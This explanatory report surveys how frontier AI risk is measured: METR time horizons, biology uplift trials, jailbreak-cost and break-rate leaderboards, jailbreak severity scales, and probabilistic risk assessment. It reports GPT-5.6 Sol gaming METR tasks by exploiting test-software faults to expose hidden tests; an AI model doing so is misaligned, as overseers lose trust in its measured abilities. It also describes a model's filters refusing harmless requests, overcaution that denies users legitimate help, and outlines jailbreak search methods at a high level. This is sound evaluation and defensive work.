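FUSE also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous, including agents that work alone for long periods, groups of agents, attacks through connected tools, and images and sound. Its attacker does no laboratory work, so a high severity score means that an answer looks usable, not that anyone has carried it out. Nor does FUSE measure harm in real deployment, which depends on who uses the model and what they intend. A small cybersecurity pilot did give three older models tools in a sealed environment. All three scored above 98% on the knowledge questions, so those questions could no longer be used to distinguish between them.

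### Task length as a unit

Agents are the subject of METR's time horizon, which has a unit that anyone can understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation obtains it. Skilled professionals first attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve that relates their success to the length of the task. In its simplest form:

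P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 10 hours and β is 0.86, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 50-hour one. This agent's 80% horizon is therefore two hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon, so anyone who quotes a horizon has to state the success rate. METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons. The UK institute's cyber figures use an 80% success rate, so they cannot be compared with METR's 50% figures.

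A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. The people METR times start with little background, like new employees, so someone who knows the project would also be faster. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do half of every kind of two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks near that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

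Time has a true zero, so one time horizon can be twice another, but doubling the time does not always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a steady relationship between human time and difficulty. Tasks hardly became harder for the systems as human time rose from two minutes to 30. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

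The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog analysis, found that plausible errors in them could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate was much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes all the tasks look too long would raise every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. METR's measure is therefore better suited to tracking progress than to deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold of, say, 40 hours.

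### When models outgrow the test

METR needs tasks that an agent fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By spring 2026, METR was running short of such tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR labels measurements above that length unreliable. A test is saturated when the strongest models score near the top, so it can no longer separate them or show how far their abilities exceed what it requires.

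The uncertainty grows quickly near the limit. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from five to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also begin to matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a more serious problem in June because it cheated by exploiting faults in the test software, for example to reveal hidden tests or extract source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) could treat these attempts in three ways.

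| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared, and only a little on the time horizon.

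METR has since extended the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, a test whose longest task takes a month would soon be too easy, and having professionals spend months on each task would be slow and expensive. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates.

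Longer tasks are also harder to mark, because much research cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the added tasks. Models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon cannot describe both this kind of work and work that can be checked automatically. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

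A model's measured capability depends on the test conditions as much as on the subject matter. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on a separate set of tasks without letting it reason in writing before it answered. The paper put Astra's 50% horizon somewhere between eight minutes and an hour, and Astra was close to saturating that set too. This condition matters for oversight because monitors can only read reasoning that a model writes down.

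The time horizon is most relevant to the risks of loss of control and automated AI research, because both require long stretches of independent work on computers. It does not measure safeguards or whether a model would misuse its abilities, and it provides little information about biology.

### Trials with people

Of the three approaches, uplift trials most closely match the biological thresholds in safety frameworks. Researchers recruit people of a defined skill level, randomly assign some of them to use a model, and give the rest only the baseline, usually the internet. Assessors who do not know which group each person was in then score the results.

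Trials often report the effect as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate" in the computer-based study described earlier. But 4.16 was the odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a smaller factor. The gap between the two factors grows with the starting rate. With an odds ratio of 4, a success rate of 50% rises to 80%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

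*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest trial of laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and attempted five tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

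The models may still have helped despite this result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but a modest effect remains quite possible.

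Results were much stronger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices scored 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test with the internet and 28% with models. Experts without AI scored 22%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was only partly randomised. The researchers randomly assigned 47 participants who could program to work either with or without models, but another ten, from non-scientific fields, alternated between the two.

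Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and novices who used them scored 25%. A model's own score can therefore be a poor guide to how well a novice will do with its help. The laboratory trial also suggests this, since participants struggled to get accurate help with genetic sequences and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

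### Different baselines, different people

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, is the largest study by number of participants. Its 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks instead of working in a laboratory. Some used a model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some began with a search engine and revised their plans with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

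Under Gupta and colleagues' decision rule, an increase counts as "material uplift" only if it is statistically significant and is at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who start from scratch and for people who revise a plan. The pre-release model met this rule only for radiological weapons, and it no longer did after Amazon added safeguards. For biological weapons, reviewers rated 19% of the sampled help as expert-level, but there was no material uplift. A model can evidently give expert-level help without making a novice's plan much better than one based on a web search.

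Such a rule makes results more comparable, but it is demanding. A model that greatly helped beginners but did nothing for people with an existing plan would not meet it. A smaller study is also less likely to reach statistical significance, whatever the model can do. In a small trial by the developers of a model called Beam, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model tested gives novices material help, but a small sample is weak support for that conclusion. The baseline was also another model, Kimi K3, instead of the internet.

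| Study | Participants | Baseline | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* | 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Internet without AI | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 biology novices, most of them able to program | Internet without AI | Questions and coding, up to 13 hours | Odds ratio 4.16 |
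| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, most with some relevant coursework | Search engine | Written plans | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices | Kimi K3 | Written plan | No significant difference |

The four results cannot all be compared with one another because their baselines differ. If Beam and Kimi K3 both helped people far more than the internet did, a trial of one against the other could still show no difference. The participants also differ. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a completed biology degree from the biological part of the study, whereas Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to someone with a science degree. Novices may gain more from a model because they start with less knowledge, or gain less because they cannot recognise its mistakes.

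The first two studies also gave participants several models at once. This is realistic, since an attacker can use more than one, but the results therefore describe access to AI in mid-2025 and cannot rank individual models. A separate comparison for each model would require far more people. If 6% of people succeed without help, a trial needs about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 12%. Testing FUSE's 12 models this way, with one shared internet group, would take more than 4,500 participants. Turning the uplift into expected deaths would still require estimates of how many attackers exist and how often they would succeed.

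Trials are also slow. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that four leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a major biology benchmark, and took a team of four more than a year. The co-author proposes running such trials about every six months with several models, and using the results to interpret the cheaper tests, which developers would continue to run on every release. If models that score 50 on a test barely help people in the laboratory, and models that score 80 help them a great deal, the score would start to indicate how dangerous a model is, which it does not do today.

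For this to work, successive trials would need the same kind of participants and at least one unchanged baseline. A group that has internet access but no AI is becoming harder to maintain, because search engines now include AI answers that researchers have to block. Results may also understate what attackers could do later, since many participants were still learning to use the models and 40% never uploaded an image for help. The co-author also accepts that waiting up to six months for the next trial is tolerable when a developer can tighten a model's safeguards afterwards, but not when anyone can already download the weights.

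## Can safeguards and their failures be scored on one scale?

A developer can tighten a model's filters in a day, so testers have to measure safeguards separately from capabilities, and more often. Two public rankings now measure the safeguards of leading models. FAR.AI's gives the cost in dollars of getting past them, and Gray Swan's gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Neither measures how serious a failure is, and Anthropic has proposed a third scale for that. How often a safeguard fails doesn't determine how serious its failures are, so the three measures don't combine into one.

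### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

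The testers assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from a common set of building blocks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The testers first tried each candidate on eight harmful requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72.

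| Model | Universal in at least one domain, of 1,000 random candidates | Same, of 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random candidates and 77% of the expert's were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 2% and 46% were. A skilled attacker would therefore need far fewer tries than the dollar figures are based on. For this reason, FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls its numbers optimistic. However, they also leave out the cost of acquiring the skill.

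The $14,000 figure is a lower limit on the cost. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would, and FAR.AI converts that rate into a cost. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would get the same figure even if one were ten times harder to break than the other. All four models have this figure in biology because no candidate was universal in that domain. That result is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement's statement that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested".

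Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that no known or easily found version of the tested jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with these weapons or cyberattacks. Since FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use, a model that fails it has weaker protection than its developer could have provided. Passing proves much less, because the tests left out the often more powerful jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts.

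Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct or how much they would help someone. If a weak model is expensive to break and a strong one is cheap to break, the difference in danger may therefore be larger or smaller than the difference in price.

### What the dollars depend on

The report's more detailed cost estimate is roughly the product of four quantities:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works × correction for near-duplicates

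The price per attempt is what the developer charges for using the model. If xAI halved its prices, Grok's safeguards would appear half as strong even though they hadn't changed.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on the attacker's assumed testing strategy. FAR.AI assumes an attacker who tests each candidate on eight requests, then runs a longer test of 103 requests on only the promising ones. The longer test is enough to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85%. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost for an attacker who runs the longer test on every candidate.

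| Domain | Grok 4.5, thrifty attacker | Grok 4.5, other attacker | Gemini 3.1 Pro, thrifty attacker | Gemini 3.1 Pro, other attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

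The report calls safeguards weak if breaking them costs less than $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. Gemini's cyber safeguards are therefore moderate against one attacker and strong against the other. The order of the models is much more stable, with Grok the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. A threshold such as "at least $5,000" would need to specify the attacker, but a buyer could tell which of these models has the weakest safeguards without that detail.

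The order of the domains is less stable. The launch announcement lists Grok's cyber figure as $24, its lowest in any domain. This seems to be the simple average, total testing spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. In the more detailed estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok failed. Someone deciding which of Grok's weaknesses to fix first could reach opposite conclusions depending on which calculation they used.

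Near-duplicates may explain part of the difference. Ten working jailbreaks that are all variations on one idea expose a model less than ten unrelated ones, and an attacker searching at random is less likely to come across the idea. Timm and colleagues therefore measure the overlap between candidates, which is the number of building blocks that two of them share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose that ten jailbreaks work equally well and every pair has an overlap of 0.5. Their effective number is:

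10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

The correction then multiplies the estimated cost by 10 / 1.8, or about 5.5.

Grading errors also affect the results. AI graders decided whether each answer counted as a success, and the testers checked them against human labels on 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes overall, and a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would appear to work on only 67% and would not count as universal. In cyber, where the graders missed 11% of real successes, a jailbreak with a true success rate of about 85% would count as universal.

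The miss rate probably varies from one jailbreak to another, and the graders recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. Biology safeguards may also be stronger. When testers sent biology requests without a jailbreak, all four services blocked more than 80% of them before the model produced an answer. Even so, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence for Grok and Gemini than it looks.

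### The chance of a break

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt at a jailbreak succeeds. The company, which specialises in AI security, publishes this figure for chemical and biological misuse for 54 models. The results for three models released in November 2026 are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
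| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These percentages are easier to interpret than FAR.AI's dollar figures, and they do not depend on what a developer charges. They can also distinguish two well-protected models, whereas FAR.AI could only give both of its strongest models the same lower limit.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train their models on them. Outsiders must therefore trust the company's choice of items and its marking. Gray Swan also publishes an independence policy, which matters because the company has a stake in the results. Its change log lists results for a model version labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so it seems to test its own product on at least one of its benchmarks. The log also mentions a credit to Meta on a benchmark for cheating by agents, and Meta develops models that such a tracker would cover.

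The two units can rank the same models differently. Suppose one jailbreak in 1,000 works on every request to model A and the other 999 never work, while every jailbreak works on 5% of requests to model B. The chance of a break per attempt is 0.1% for A and 5% for B, so A looks 50 times safer. FAR.AI's method would rank B as safer, because A has a universal jailbreak that an attacker can find and reuse, and B has none.

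Other groups use different units. FUSE scores defence out of 100, and the industry consortium MLCommons reports how far a model's safety score falls when someone attacks it. A fall is hard to interpret without the starting score. A model that drops from 90 to 70 loses more than one that drops from 50 to 45, but it is still safer under attack. MLCommons warns that its automated marking is not yet accurate enough for high-stakes decisions.

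### From one attempt to fifty

A real attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, Astra's 1.4% failure rate for chemical weapons would become about 51% over 50 attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% would become about 95%. After 200 attempts the figures would be 94% and almost 100%, so the fourfold difference between the models on the first attempt would nearly disappear. Someone could use the same measurement to say that Astra's safeguards stop 98.6% of attempts or that they fail against about half of attackers who try 50 times.

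Attempts are not independent in practice, as Gray Swan's public contest in November shows. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 165 would have had a 99% chance of at least one break. Only 1,179 participants (26%) achieved one. A few very active participants may have sent most of the messages, which would explain some of the gap. But the successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that people who found a working method reused it many times.

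Suppose Astra's 1.4% came from 14 jailbreaks in 1,000 that always work and 986 that never do. Someone who picked one and repeated it 50 times would have a 1.4% chance of success. Someone who tried 50 different ones would have about a 51% chance of finding one that works, and could then reuse it and succeed every time.

Attackers can also learn from a model's replies, which raises their chances of success, while a company can lower those chances by closing an account after several suspicious requests. It would be more informative to report the share of attackers who have succeeded after one, ten, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with the rule for when the company closes an account. Medical researchers report survival after an operation similarly. Unlike a price or a single percentage, the resulting curve would show whether a safeguard stops most attackers or only delays them.

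### Refusing too much

A model that refused every request would have a break rate of zero and an unlimited price on FAR.AI's scale, but hardly anyone would want to use it. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards a model both for refusing dangerous requests and for helping with innocent ones. Its five tests include one of the company's own, which checks whether a model still refuses when common jailbreaks are used.

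This drawback is relevant to Fable 5's strong result. Anthropic says it deliberately set the model's cybersecurity filters to block many harmless requests, with a larger safety margin than for earlier models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article, reports first-hand that a request to Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks triggered the filters and went to an older model instead.

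Combining a safeguard's break rate and its rate of mistaken refusals into one score requires deciding how many mistaken refusals are as bad as one break. One useful answer about a biological weapon could matter more than thousands of refused homework questions, but a hospital's security team might reasonably prefer a model that refuses less. Publishing the two rates separately would let each reader decide how to weigh them.

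### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Neither a price nor a break rate measures how much damage a successful jailbreak could do. In June 2026 this gap contributed to users in many countries losing access to a leading model. According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide.

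The government considered a leading model a national security risk because people could manipulate it into producing tools for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was close to routine defensive work. In the company's own tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

The safeguards did fail, but the failure may have given attackers almost nothing new, so both sides could have been right about their facts. They had no agreed way to weigh the failure against how little it may have helped attackers. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in a low estimate, though outsiders could test its claim about other models.

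On 30 June Anthropic announced that it would restore access. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified this. That figure measures how well the filter blocks one technique, but not how serious the weakness was or how well the filter would handle a different technique.

Independent researchers have faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers assess reported jailbreaks with opaque internal methods and have an incentive to play down their severity. They want a shared public method. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and publishes the leaderboard, so he is a party to such disagreements.

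### Rating the severity of a single jailbreak

Anthropic responded to the dispute with a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which covers only cybersecurity. The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Adds nothing new (0) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
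| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? | One software flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled work and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

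The total places the jailbreak in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (no real severity) to CJS-4 (which Anthropic calls critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and assigns CJS-0.

Raters may raise the calculated band but not lower it. They might raise it if the model revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to fix the weakness, or if the jailbreak became much worse in combination with another. The ban on lowering bands stops a company from explaining away a high rating, but the company can still choose low scores on the axes in the first place. A cautious company will also tend to raise more ratings than a relaxed one, so a count of "critical" jailbreaks could make the cautious company's model look worse.

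Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial. If someone used a jailbreak to find it today, the model would be doing the same thing, but the rating would fall to CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the gain would be zero.

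This moving baseline suits a security team that must decide what to fix today. But it makes the scale unsuitable for tracking safeguards over time, because ratings can fall when other tools improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google avoid this by comparing models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021. A CJS rating should at least include a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

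Raters also need to decide whether a rival model with weak safeguards counts as an existing tool. If it does, the ease of breaking Grok 4.5 would lower the rating of a similar failure in Fable 5. Each developer could then cite the weakest model on the market, and the last company whose safeguards failed would receive the mildest rating. If it does not, the scale would overstate what an attacker gains from the failure, since the attacker can already use the rival model.

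0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different severity score, from a programme that collects reports of AI security flaws. It is a weighted sum out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it works on + 0.30 × quality of the answers)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95. 0DIN's score describes how widespread a weakness is, so a jailbreak that works on more companies' models scores higher. Under CJS, which is closer to describing what one more failure adds, the same breadth could lower the rating, because an attacker who can get the help elsewhere gains less from any one model.

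By November the effort had moved from one company to an industry body. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating system based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to Anthropic's first three axes. It is unclear from this list whether the Forum dropped discoverability or made it part of ease of deployment. The choice would matter because a technique that works at once calls for a very different response if it is public than if it is secret.

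The clearest change is in who backs the scale. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists the body's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include the company that reportedly found the June jailbreak and the company whose model it affected. They do not include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's test.

### The comparison with software flaws

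Both proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gives software makers, security teams and regulators a common vocabulary, but its history also suggests some limits of a jailbreak scale.

Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS measures severity "in a vacuum". The score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. The article cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision procedure that considers more factors.

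Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would be useful, but much of the evidence would be in developers' private records of user requests. The deployment context also matters, but the CJS axes do not cover what a jailbroken model can access.

The analogy is also imperfect because a software flaw usually stays the same until someone patches it, whereas a jailbreak may work only some of the time. A developer can also change the filters overnight without changing the model's name. Two raters who test what appears to be the same product a month apart could therefore get different results that are both correct.

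Adding the four axis scores is mathematically questionable because they are ordinal, so a point on one axis need not add as much danger as a point on another. For example, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes gives an attacker expert-level help with one specific flaw, through a difficult and secret technique. A jailbreak that scores 1 on each axis gives slight help with several tasks and is a little easier to find and use. Both total 4, so the total doesn't show which is worse.

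Adding the scores would make sense if a point on any axis always multiplied the danger by the same factor, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. Anthropic describes its scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests something similar. But someone would have to show that one more point for discoverability increases the danger about as much as one more point for capability gain. Until then, publishing the four scores with the band would preserve information that the total hides. The rule that lets raters raise the band helps with the first jailbreak in the example only if they recognise the problem.

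A common scale also requires different people to give similar scores to the same case. FAR.AI's human markers agreed well on whether an answer was a successful jailbreak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they were colleagues who had practised together on ten examples, and they only had to answer yes or no. CJS requires four graded judgements and then allows a discretionary increase, so agreement between a developer and a government could easily be lower.

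Who controls the scale may affect those judgements. Resilient Cyber warns that companies would have a credibility problem if they ran the scale used to rate their own failures, and suggests giving it to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws in general, and the article's author is a founding member of that project. The concern about companies running the scale applies whichever body takes over.

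A blind trial would test both the scale and its raters. Developers, government testers and independent researchers would separately score the same past jailbreaks, using the same list of existing tools, and publish every axis score. If Anthropic and the US government had scored the June jailbreak this way, they might still have disagreed about the response, but they could have seen whether they disagreed about what the jailbreak gave attackers, how widely it worked, or how easily others could find it.

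## Can catastrophic risk be stated as a probability and a loss?

A jailbreak's severity rating and a knowledge score can't be added together, but both could help estimate how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Probability and loss would be the most widely applicable measures. In principle, analysts could use them to compare a biology risk with a cyber risk, a filtered product with an unfiltered one, or the risks of AI with those of earthquakes and air crashes.

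Estimates of probability and loss would also let regulators limit risk itself. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of US aviation rules, under which failures that prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, one aircraft flying continuously would have such a failure about once in 114,000 years, while a fleet of 10,000 would have one roughly every 11 years, so the figure means little without its unit, flight hours. An AI figure would also have to specify whether it covers one model or all of them, and over what period.

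A numerical estimate is also useful because it can be proved wrong. The claim that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold is false if yearly losses barely change, whereas the claim that AI will increase it "significantly" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

### Four inputs and their errors

Suppose that people attempt 100 biological attacks a year and that 20% of the attempts use a certain model. The model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and each success kills 10,000 people. The model then adds:

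100 × 0.20 × (0.003 − 0.001) × 10,000 = 400 expected deaths a year

In most years it would add no deaths at all, and about once in 25 years it would add 10,000.

Nobody knows any of these inputs well. Uplift trials could measure the rise in success, but the largest laboratory trial so far could not establish whether models helped. Suppose each input may be too high or too low by a factor of three.

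| Input | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 33 | 100 | 300 |
| Share that use the model | 6.7% | 20% | 60% |
| Rise in the chance of success, in percentage points | 0.067 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Deaths per success | 3,333 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Added deaths a year | About 5 | 400 | 32,400 |

The highest total is more than 6,500 times the lowest. A regulator with a limit of 1,000 deaths a year could not tell whether this model exceeded it.

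Historical data can rule out some inputs. Even without the model, the best guesses imply one successful attack every ten years, since 100 attempts a year with a 0.1% chance each give 0.1 successes a year. At that rate, the chance of seeing no successful attack in 30 years would be only about 5%, yet no biological attack in the past 30 years has killed close to 10,000 people. The guess for the number of attempts or their chance of success is therefore probably too high. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on real estimates. Most other AI risks have too little data for such a check.

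### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear reactor or a spacecraft by tracing the sequences of events that could lead to disaster and giving each one a probability and a severity. This is called probabilistic risk assessment. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned it into a spreadsheet for AI systems, which takes assessors through these steps:

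1. They describe the system, its safeguards and how much access they had to it, and choose a period, such as one year or five.
2. They go through a list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and connections to the outside world, and of the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they ask what would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level.
3. They write scenarios as chains of cause and effect, working forwards from a capability and backwards from a harm. Some scenarios involve a system that is very good at something dangerous, others one that fails at something important.
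4. They give each scenario one of six severity levels.
5. They estimate the probability of each link in the chain and use the result to choose one of nine likelihood levels.
6. A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card shows the highest level in each category.

In its simplest form, the calculation in the fifth step is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misuse occurs)

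Assessors use test results at this step. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, assessors would treat that as partial evidence about one link and record their reasons for the weight they gave it.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example from Wisakanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
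| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

Most likelihood levels cover a factor of ten. In the invented example, the model adds about a 4% chance a year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That chance falls in the likelihood level from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the attack's severity is level 3, so the risk level is 6. The low inputs give risk level 5 and the high inputs give 7.

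The wide bands thus reduce a 6,500-fold range to three neighbouring levels. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But with bands this wide, a safeguard could cut a yearly risk from 9% to 2% without changing its level.

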